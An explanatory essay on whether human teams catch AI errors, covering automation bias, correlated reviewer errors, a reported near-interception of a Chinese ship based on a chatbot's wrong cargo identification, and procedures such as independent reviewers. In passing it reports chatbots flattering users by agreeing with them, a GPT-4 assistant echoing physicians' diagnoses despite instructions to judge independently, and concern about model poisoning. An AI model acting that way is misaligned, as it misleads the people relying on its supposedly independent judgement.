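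Experienced people can reject good AI advice and accept bad AI advice in the same contest. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Overall, the players and AI did better together than either did alone.

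When one of the AIs agreed with the players' wrong first answer, under-reliance (dismissing the correct suggestion) rose to 64.5%. The worst case for a staff officer may therefore be a system that makes the same mistake she does, because its agreement looks like independent confirmation.

The same players had the opposite problem, trusting an AI for too long, when they had to decide in advance whether it could answer without them. Teams could silence an AI teammate for the rest of a game, and 73% of the time they did so later than was best, after it had already lost them points. In 18% of cases they silenced it too early, and this mistake was larger, averaging almost ten questions out of twenty. These were hobbyists playing for points, but an air-defence crew faces a similar choice when it decides whether to leave a system in automatic mode.

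In real emergencies, people also fail to use good advice. Dispatchers in Copenhagen, who dealt with many false alerts, and trauma teams in Germany both did this.

### Losing skills over months

None of these experiments followed people through months of daily use. Someone who uses AI every day might also lose the ability to work without it. As their skills faded from lack of practice, they would become less able to recognise a wrong answer, and the software would seem even more worth following.

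The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied endoscopists working without AI after they had become used to it. Shaw and Nave cite the study as a sign that repeatedly deferring to AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it.

A decline like this can have causes other than lost skill. If the later patients were healthier, doctors would find less disease whatever their ability. A heavier caseload could leave less time for each examination. The doctors might also have kept their skill but scanned the screen less actively because they were used to the system pointing things out. That would still harm patients if the software failed, but a few sessions without AI might restore the habit of active scanning, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Separating these explanations would take a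 comparison group that never used AI and repeated tests after the AI was removed.

Surveys have also linked confidence in AI to less effort at critical thinking. But people are poor judges of their own effort, and someone who checks less because the task is easy may give the same survey answers as someone who has stopped caring. It is also unclear whether confidence in AI reduces effort, since people who dislike effortful thinking may already be drawn to AI. Shaw and Nave's experiments add behavioural evidence for the link, because people who expressed more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected the trust they reported. Neither the surveys nor the experiments followed people for long enough to see their thinking change.

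There seem to be no comparable measurements for soldiers, dispatchers or ambulance crews. The staff-college organisers worried that junior officers would lose skills by handing their analysis to AI, and paramedics told Hou and colleagues that they feared losing their judgement, but nobody tested either group before and after months of use. The endoscopy result may not carry over directly, because an endoscopist performs the same examination many times a week, so a change in performance shows up quickly. A planning staff may go years without fighting the kind of battle it plans for, and would have few ways of noticing that its planning had got worse.

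## Whether a team catches the AI's errors

A team should be more likely than one person to catch an AI's errors, provided that some members have their own grounds for doubting its output. A dispatcher may accept a wrong alert, for example, but the paramedic at the door can see the patient. Similarly, an officer who trusts a bad plan still has to brief it to people who know the roads. If team members all rely on the same AI output, they may have no reason to question it.

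### Three reviewers and one summary

Suppose three officers review every intelligence report before a commander acts on it, and each misses an error 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error in 0.8% of cases:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Now suppose the officers work from a shared AI summary that misleads all three of them in 10% of cases. Each still misses 20% of errors overall, so a test of any one officer would show no change. In the other 90% of cases, each officer's miss rate must then be

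(0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 1/9, or about 11%

and the share of errors that all three miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

Out of 1,000 errors, about 101 now get past the whole team instead of 8. These are common-cause errors, in which one fault misleads several checkers at once, so their checks are not independent. Adding more people who read the same summary hardly helps, but adding one person who hasn't seen it helps a great deal.

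| Reviewers | Errors that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.8% |
| Three who share the summary | 10.1% |
| Four who share the summary | 10.0% |
| Three who share it and one who has not seen it | 2.0% |

The summary could improve every officer's work and still weaken the team. If it cut each officer's miss rate from 20% to 12% but misled all three at once in 10% of cases, the team would miss about 10% of errors, over twelve times as many as before. Testing officers one at a time would show their individual improvement but not the team's decline.

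These figures are invented, and the true rate for the team without AI would be above 0.8%, because officers who trained together and use the same maps also make the same mistakes. A bad summary also doesn't always mislead everyone, since one officer may happen to know the ship or the bridge in question. Experiments are needed to measure how often that prevents a team's error.

### Aircrews and groups

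Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can check the other. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested whether a second pilot protects against faulty automation. Two-person crews flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one that didn't exist. The crews showed automation bias much as pilots flying alone had. After a false warning of an engine fire, some crew members remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

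Such false memories are a particular problem for a team because, if both pilots recall a confirming sign, each can honestly support the other's account, and discussion will make them surer. An earlier experiment with students, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), also found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. The aids in both experiments were much simpler than current AI, and users could not ask them for reasons.

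Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups with individuals on a different task, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and they gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions. Groups may rely on the AI more because its answer gives members who disagree a convenient way to settle the matter.

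Two more recent experiments, both described earlier, are more encouraging. Gor and colleagues' trivia teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion, and most of Zercher and colleagues' airline committees rejected the AI's wrong recommendation, though they usually still chose wrongly. The trivia players had agreed on an answer before they saw the AI's, and the committee members had memorised separate facts. By contrast, the groups judging defendants had no separate roles or private knowledge, and both pilots in a cockpit watch the same instruments. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but as the arithmetic predicts, teams seemed to reject the AI's errors more often when they had an answer or information of their own.

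### Drone operators with misleading cues

Some teams never discuss their decisions. Several operators may each watch a video feed and send in a judgement, and software then combines the judgements. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) examined how a misleading AI affects such a team.

Seventeen young adults each wore a virtual-reality headset and watched the view from a simulated drone. When an object came into sight, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI had classified it as a target and blue if it had not. Participants had two and a half seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew the AI could be wrong.

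Everyone worked alone. The researchers later combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of two to eight and compared ways of reaching a joint decision. When the AI's cue was right and the light was poor, a majority vote of eight people was right 99% of the time. When the cue was wrong, the results were very different:

| Who or what decides, when the cue is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
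| Average person alone | 43.5% |
| Majority vote of eight | 42.6% |
| Eight votes weighted by confidence | 54.4% |
| Eight votes weighted by brain signals | 68.3% |
| Best individual | 82.6% |

A majority vote strengthens whichever way the members already lean. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. If each is right only 43.5% of the time, the majority does worse than one person:

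3 × 0.435² × 0.565 + 0.435³ ≈ 0.40

Weighting votes by confidence is meant to fix this by giving more influence to people with good reason to be sure. Suppose two operators call a truck a target with a confidence of 40 each, and a third, who has seen it clearly, calls it harmless with a confidence of 90. The third operator wins 90 to 80. But if the red marker raises the other two operators' confidence to 70 each, they win 140 to 90.

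When the cue was wrong in the experiment, confidence was still weakly correlated with accuracy (0.16), which is why weighting answers by confidence beat the simple majority. But even the most confident answers were right only 58% of the time, so a commander would have learned little by asking people how sure they were.

The best individual did far better than any of the voting rules, so some people did resist the AI. But researchers can identify that person only after they know the answers. Baker and colleagues propose using brain activity to estimate which judgements are reliable. They recorded the activity with scalp electrodes before each person responded, and trained a program to make the estimate. They argue that the visual system often registers the object correctly even when the person goes along with the AI.

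Seventeen people are too few to establish that. The 11.7 million simulated decisions the researchers point to came from regrouping the same people, which doesn't enlarge the sample. Seventeen people can form 24,310 different teams of eight, but each person belongs to nearly half of them. The simulated teams also worked more like a vote than most high-stakes teams do, because operators couldn't talk to each other and so couldn't point out that the "launcher" was a tractor.

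*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the AI that gave fast cues with one that gave slower but more accurate cues, again using seventeen people and simulated teams. When the fast AI was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time and teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time. When the slow AI was wrong, those figures were 61.1% and 100%.

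The researchers argue that a delay lets people form their own impression first, so they are less likely to make the same mistake together. This fits the trivia result, but the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the delay. Eight people who erred independently and were each right 61.1% of the time would reach only about 73% by majority vote, so something else must have helped the simulated teams reach a perfect score, perhaps the way the researchers weighted the votes or a small number of trials.

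### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the passages of their article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people familiar with the episode said the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

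The report came from an analyst at a special operations command. According to Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to others in the military. Just before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake and called off the operation.

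| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reads the chatbot's answer | The analyst accepted the wrong identification | Missed |
| The analyst writes it up | AI put the finding into the usual format | Missed, and harder to see afterwards |
| Others receive the report | The military began preparing to intercept the ship | Missed |
| Officials review the operation | They examined the intelligence behind the report | Caught |

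The planners, the aircrews and the boarding party all depended on one identification, so the number of people involved in the preparations added no evidence about the cargo. Each group may have taken the others' activity as a sign that the intelligence was reliable, although CNN's sources do not describe what they thought.

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Analysts' own writing often shows how sure they are and how much they know about a subject. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, similarly says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". A reader of a rough note saying "the chatbot thinks this is nuclear equipment" would have known what to ask, but the standard format made the same guess look like a finding that had passed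 through the normal process.

The check that worked was going back to the underlying material, which Zercher and colleagues recommend for facts that no team member can confirm. It came very late, when aircraft were reportedly airborne. In his summary, Schuler does not explain what prompted it. A rule requiring the check would be more reassuring than one official happening to feel uneasy. Schuler does relay CNN's finding that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

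Nearly all of this rests on the four anonymous sources. One of them made the two most quoted claims, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Without seeing the analyst's question and the chatbot's reply, outsiders can't tell whether the model invented the identification, misread the manifest or followed a leading question.

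Other outlets' reports do not add confirmation, because they all derive from CNN's. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* introduced a mistake by crediting the analyst with discovering the problem, whereas CNN credits officials.

If the sources are right, the episode shows that an AI error can get through several stages of a real military organisation. It can't show how often this happens, because errors that a colleague quickly corrects or that nobody discovers don't make the news.

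### Shared responsibility, rank and haste

People also check less when they expect others to check. In a classic 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear, through an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

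Diffused responsibility can make a team worse at catching errors than one careful person, even when the members' mistakes have no common cause. In the earlier example, each officer misses 20% of errors. If each of the three relaxes because two colleagues will also look, and misses 60% instead, all three miss 0.6³, or about 22%, which is slightly worse than one officer working alone. AI may add to the problem by seeming to be another reviewer. An officer may assume that the software checked the source and that the analyst checked the software, when neither check happened.

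Bystanders who can't see each other are a poor model of a trained crew, whose members have assigned duties. But crews also learn from each other what counts as normal. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, explored this with a computer simulation of 400 artificial agents. At each step an agent could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or accept it only after checking. When agents merely learned from their neighbours' experience, they came to agree about how good the AI was, but over-reliance stayed about the same. When the sight of neighbours accepting answers unchecked also made doing so more attractive, over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. (The measure gives 1 for accepting a wrong answer unchecked and 0.5 for a partly right one.)

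The simulation had no human participants, and Biswas assumed that using the AI without checking it spreads from person to person. The result follows from that assumption, so the simulation doesn't test whether it is true. The result does suggest looking at whether new staff in a control room ever see an experienced colleague check the AI.

Team members who notice a problem may keep quiet because of rank, and when they do speak up, a superior may dismiss the concern. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. As one of them began its take-off, its flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway. The captain wrongly replied that it had and continued the take-off.

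AI advice could make such a challenge harder or easier. If a colonel has already endorsed the software's assessment, a sergeant who doubts it has to contradict both. If nobody senior has committed to it, criticising the software may be less awkward than criticising an officer who wrote the plan and has a career to protect. Which effect is stronger probably depends on when the senior person speaks. Chiang and colleagues' groups and the simulated drone teams had no ranks, so those studies did not test this.

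Time pressure affects a whole staff as well as each person in it. A former senior military official who worked on deploying AI in combat told Defense One that a force works through its prepared target list in about two weeks, and that demand then shifts to new ones: "Now you're demanding targets. Well, how fast can you generate targets?" AI speeds up generating candidate targets much more than it speeds up checking them. If a six-person cell has a total of 60 working hours a day, it can spend three hours on each of 20 candidates, but only 18 minutes on each of 200. The team would then catch fewer errors even if every officer were as conscientious as before.

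The pressure also comes from the Defense Secretary. According to Schuler, Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to make the US military an "AI-first" force. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported in May that some military leaders were uncomfortable with the pace.

### What is established about AI targeting in the Iran war

The role of AI in choosing targets in Iran came into dispute in 2026. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites media reports that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude during operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. Defense One reports that military planners in the Middle East kept using Anthropic's products after the Pentagon had declared them a supply-chain risk and begun to replace them.

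This reporting supports the claim that planners used the software, but it doesn't establish that an AI error caused any particular strike, or that a team had a chance to catch such an error and failed. A strike that killed the wrong people in this war can't count as evidence about human-AI teams unless an investigation traces the decision behind it.

The better-supported concern is that staff may not be prepared to catch the AI's errors. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not know how the military was using it. The former military official guessed that AI companies had only one or two people on site, if any, to help users. Staff who have not learned where a model tends to fail have to find out during operations, from errors they may not recognise.

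### When members begin to reason alike

The common causes so far have been single wrong outputs. A team could also gradually lose its independence if its members all think problems through with the same model and so come to approach them in the same way.

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence that language models make people's expression and thinking more alike. (Defense One calls it an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, but its three authors work at the University of Southern California, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research only funded it.) In creative-work experiments cited in the paper, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more similar to other participants'. In another experiment, people who wrote with a model built to favour a particular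 opinion moved towards that opinion in a later survey.

A planning staff relies on differences between its members more than most groups do. The mathematics is similar to that of the three reviewers. Suppose n analysts each estimate the size of an enemy force, each is typically wrong by s, and r is the correlation between their errors. The typical error of their average is

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

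If five analysts are each typically off by 20 tanks and their errors are unrelated, their average is off by about 9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is off by about 15. With that correlation, even the average of fifty analysts would be off by about 14, which is less accurate than the average of five whose errors are unrelated.

Dehghani told Defense One that models favour linear, step-by-step reasoning, which may discourage experienced intelligence analysts from using the intuition that helps them notice rare exceptions. Those exceptions matter because an enemy who wants to deceive a staff will try to look like the ordinary case. The review cites a test in which most vehicles followed a simple classification rule but a few broke it. Reasoning step by step made GPT-4o four times slower to learn the correct labels, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions.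 But GPT-4o is an old model, and its mistakes are not evidence that people who use it will make the same ones.

Sourati and colleagues call their article an opinion, and most of the evidence they cite concerns individuals writing and brainstorming. None of it measured whether officers who use the same model raise fewer alternatives in a staff meeting. They also accept that variety has drawbacks. Teams need common terms and shared expectations to coordinate, and a model that leads an infantry officer and a pilot to describe the same plan in the same words may help them do so. Losing variety is more dangerous while a staff is still working out what is happening than when it is writing orders.

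Chatbots could also make disagreements within a team harder to resolve. A Princeton paper quoted by Defense One found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with users made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. If five officers each take a different first guess to the chatbot, each may arrive at the meeting surer of it. The staff would still hold a range of views, but its members would be less willing to change their minds, which is no better for the team's critical thinking.

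Dependence on one model also gives an adversary a single target. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has said he worries about troops relying too much on one tool that a rogue developer could poison. Checking its output against a second company's model would help, but perhaps less than expected. Sourati and colleagues note that language models share similar training data and designs, so two models may well make the same mistake.

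### Human teams make these mistakes too

A defender of military AI can reply that staffs without it have made equally grave errors. The crew of the Vincennes misidentified an aircraft without using a chatbot, and another case closely resembles that of the Chinese ship. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship, and inspectors eventually searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals.

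Human checks can also fail for a shared reason. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had chosen the target, believing the building was a Yugoslav military supply agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that the officers had used a badly flawed method to locate the supply agency. None of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's correct address, so the reviews before the strike could not reveal the mistake. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

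These cases show that common-cause errors existed in intelligence work before AI, but they do not show whether AI changes the risk. To find out, researchers could compare the errors that reach commanders from staffs with AI and from similar staffs without it, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. AI could increase the risk because it can turn a guess into a finished report within minutes, and because one model may serve hundreds of offices that believe they are checking each other's work.

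An AI can also catch errors that the team misses. Suppose the three independent officers, who together miss 0.8% of errors, send each report to an AI that works from the raw intelligence and misses 30% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, the share of errors that everyone misses falls to 0.24%. The AI in the staff-college wargame did something like this when it identified the fuel shortage that the logistics planners had overlooked. The benefit disappears if the officers read the AI's answer first and adopt it as their own.

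## Interfaces, procedures and training that keep a team's judgement active

How well a team catches an AI's errors depends partly on when people see its output, what form it takes, and whether someone on the team works without it. Experiments have tested several such arrangements, mostly on people working alone. Other measures have been recommended, but nobody seems to have tried them on a real team.

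### Drawing attention or telling people what to do

Software that detects a fire spreading towards a stairwell can alert the incident commander to look at the stairwell or to pull her crew out of it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call the first kind of alert an "attention signal" and the second an "action signal". They compared the two in games played by about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments, the software showed the best move in some games, only marked the moment as important in others, and gave no help in the rest.

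Both signals improved play. Showing the best move helped more on that move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. An attention signal improved the following moves too. One likely reason is that a player who is shown a move has to continue a plan she did not work out. A planning staff could have more trouble, because several people would have to continue from a decision that none of them had reasoned through.

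Attention signals alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but gave weaker players less. Poulidis and colleagues conclude that attention signals suit experienced people who have time to think, while action signals suit reliable systems and emergencies that leave no time to think, such as when two aircraft are about to collide.

The chess software was almost always right about which moments mattered, but most of the Copenhagen dispatch alerts were false. A dispatcher who investigated each one would have spent much of her attention on false alarms. The chess players also worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a signal to one person gets a whole crew to look more closely.

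### Asking for a first judgement

An interface can hide the AI's advice until the user has entered their own answer. The user then has reasons to weigh against the AI's and can see any disagreement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs of this general kind, called cognitive forcing, with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, and participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the designs also made people follow correct advice less often.

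Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Forcing designs had also failed in a 2014 controlled trial of diagnostic reasoning in emergency medicine, before anyone applied them to AI.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared two orders of work among 70 physicians, who each diagnosed up to six written cases. Some could use a customised GPT-4 from the start, while others had to answer first and then give the AI both the case and their answers.

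| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The difference in the overall score could easily be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). Physicians who made their own judgement first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

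This is reasonable evidence of the rule's drawbacks but weak evidence about whether it protects anyone, because the AI alone scored 87%, against 75% for physicians without it. A rule that limits the damage from bad advice can't help much when the advice is usually better than the user's own answer.

The trial also exposed a flaw in the usual way of applying the rule. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could therefore receive a seemingly independent second opinion that partly repeated it. GPT-4 is an old model, but an easy remedy with any model is for people to record their first judgement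 where the AI can't read it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an idea to test, that the clinician and the model each record a judgement before sharing.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol in which accountants write down a conclusion, the main evidence for it, and their confidence from 0 to 100% before the interface shows them the AI's panel. The proposal leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people cling to a wrong first answer. On a team, private notes also reveal who disagrees before anyone has heard from the AI or the commander.

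### Why explanations can backfire

Explanations meant to help people spot bad advice can also make them accept it. Readers may take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence and stop checking. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting the relevant data did not protect people from misleading predictions.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the results of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations, meant to make people fill in the rest themselves, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation. Full explanations reduced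 it further, perhaps because people could easily check an answer by tracing the path or rereading the sentence.

A military plan is harder to check. If the system recommends the north road "because the engineers reported it clear at 07:40", an officer can open the engineers' message in a minute. If the only reason given is that the road "best balances speed and risk", she has no source to check and must either redo the analysis or trust it.

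Confidence scores can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose software marks 100 recommendations as 90% certain, and 90 of them are right. The enemy then starts using decoys, and only 60 of the next 100 are right, but the screen still shows 90%. A crew that checks only low-scoring recommendations will miss all 40 errors. A score is useful only if someone keeps comparing it with results from the current operation.

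Another approach is to make the reader question the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five office writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to name an assumption behind one step of the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

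People who named assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question. But they did not do significantly better than the control group, and once the analysis adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of judging the work correctly were less than half the control group's. Answering both questions didn't help either. These results are discouraging because the Navy's critical-thinking lessons consisted largely of naming assumptions. But those lessons trained officers to doubt their own account of a subject they knew, whereas these participants spent an hour judging someone else's paperwork.

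### AI that argues against the group

A devil's advocate argues against the option a group prefers, so that the group has to defend it. People who take this role often argue half-heartedly or annoy their colleagues. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues gave this role to a language model, and two of them later worked on a larger experiment that tested a broader version of the idea.

In that experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task, choosing the best of three job candidates in a text chat. After each message, a language model rated from 0 to 100 how much the discussion would benefit from each of three interventions: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument for another candidate. It intervened only if the highest rating was above 70. The model did not have access to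 the candidates' records or the right answer.

| | No AI | Private messages to each member | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Unshared facts about the best candidate that came up (out of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The AI raised the success rate from 33% to 57% without increasing the number of messages or people's reported mental load. This is some of the best evidence that software can improve a group's discussion without giving it an answer. Because this AI supplied no facts, it also avoided the problem in the airline-committee experiment, where nobody could confirm the AI's facts.

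Part of the gain may have come from agreement rather than better thinking. A group succeeded only if it voted unanimously, and groups with the AI were much more likely to do so. Even the groups that shared the most mentioned fewer than half of the facts about the best candidate that only some members had been given. The experiment also can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because most groups received summaries too.

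In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) imitated rank among strangers in a chat. In each of 24 groups of four, they randomly made three people seniors and one a junior who disagreed with the other three. When an AI raised counterarguments of its own, usually as questions, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. In another version, the junior could send an objection privately to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. Juniors then took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied.

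This suggests that an AI critic should make disagreement normal but leave a sergeant who doubts a colonel's plan to speak for herself. In an earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one participant in a junior role said of the AI critic, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the critic wasn't worth the mental energy. These participants played their roles only for a short time, whereas real juniors could damage their careers by disagreeing.

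### A member who works without the AI

The best protection against common-cause error is a person who has not seen the AI's output. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded decisions to give some idea of how much such a person helps. In the procedure it studies, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

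The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 decisions that people had already made in ten sets of data, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The reason was what happened after a disagreement:

| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agrees with it | 34% | 71% |
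| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who received the advice usually kept their own answer. The second person more often sided with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong, probably because people and software find some of the same cases difficult. Compared with giving advice, the procedure gained 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, it would stop paying off once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%:

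11.9 ÷ (10.4 + 11.9) ≈ 0.53

The AI was right in 77% of these cases, but a deceptive enemy could make it much less accurate. The procedure also accepts any answer on which the first person and the AI agree, even if both are wrong. A staff worried about such shared errors should have its independent reader review every grave decision, not only disputed ones.

The extra work is moderate. The two disagreed in about a third of cases, so if each judgement takes six minutes, checking only those cases raises the average from six person-minutes per case to eight. Checking every case would raise it to twelve.

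The independent reader can also notice what the AI leaves out. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models working on a specific task omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. An AI asked to count tanks in a photograph might not mention the refugees beside them. No experiment seems to have tested a reader working without AI on a live military staff or in a control room, so the case for having one rests on these recombined decisions and on the arithmetic of independent checks.

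### Labels, time limits and the power to stop

Three other procedures have much less evidence behind them. They are recommendations, and their value depends on details that nobody has measured.

With a source label, readers of the report on the Chinese ship would have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. "Written with AI" is too vague to be much use, especially once most reports carry it. A better label would be: "Bridge intact. AI summary of a drone image taken at 06:10. Nobody has checked the image." Readers would then know which image to check and how old it is, and could notice when three reports depend on the same image and should count as one. The label has to stay attached when someone pastes the sentence into a briefing, which is probably where it would most often be lost.

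Teams also need a rule for when to check a recommendation, because officers under pressure may misjudge how much time they have. One option is to compare the time a check takes with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose a route recommendation is wrong 10% of the time, a wrong route delays the team by three hours, and a five-minute check finds 80% of errors. The check prevents an average delay of 0.1 × 0.8 × 180 = 14.4 minutes, which is more than the five minutes it takes, so it is worth making. If a wrong route would delay the team by only 30 minutes, the check would prevent an average delay of 2.4 minutes and wouldn't be worth making. Loss of life is hard to express in minutes, so a commander would have to set the thresholds before the operation. For the most urgent cases the rule may be not to check, as in the ambulance principle of sending no prompts that need evaluation during a cardiac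 arrest.

A staff should also accept only as many recommendations as it has time to check. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that reassigns tasks as fast as units' circumstances change, so the software's output determines the officers' workload. Officers then approve the changes without properly checking them when the fighting is most intense.

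Finally, one named person needs the authority to halt the action, because the Belgrade bombing showed that voicing a doubt may not be enough. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies concluded that people have meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can change what the system does, have enough time to do so, understand the situation, and can predict the system's behaviour. An officer who has four seconds to press a stop button does not meet all of these conditions. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) goes further and recommends mandatory human verification of lethal actions and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

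Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject the AI's recommendations and why. The rejection rate means little unless the team also knows how often the AI was right. Officers who approve 98 out of 100 recommendations may have caught the only two errors, but if only 90 recommendations were right, they approved at least eight wrong ones. Planting a few known errors in exercises would show how often officers catch them.

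### Training for the day the AI fails

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that could serve as a model for training. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among the most experienced it fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

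An instructor could plant software errors in a dispatch team's training exercise and then show the team which ones they missed. Software that is wrong once in 200 cases would make only about five errors in 1,000 cases, but an instructor can fit five into a morning. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this kind of simulation for doctors, and also recommends that they pause to think whenever the AI contradicts what they find at the bedside.

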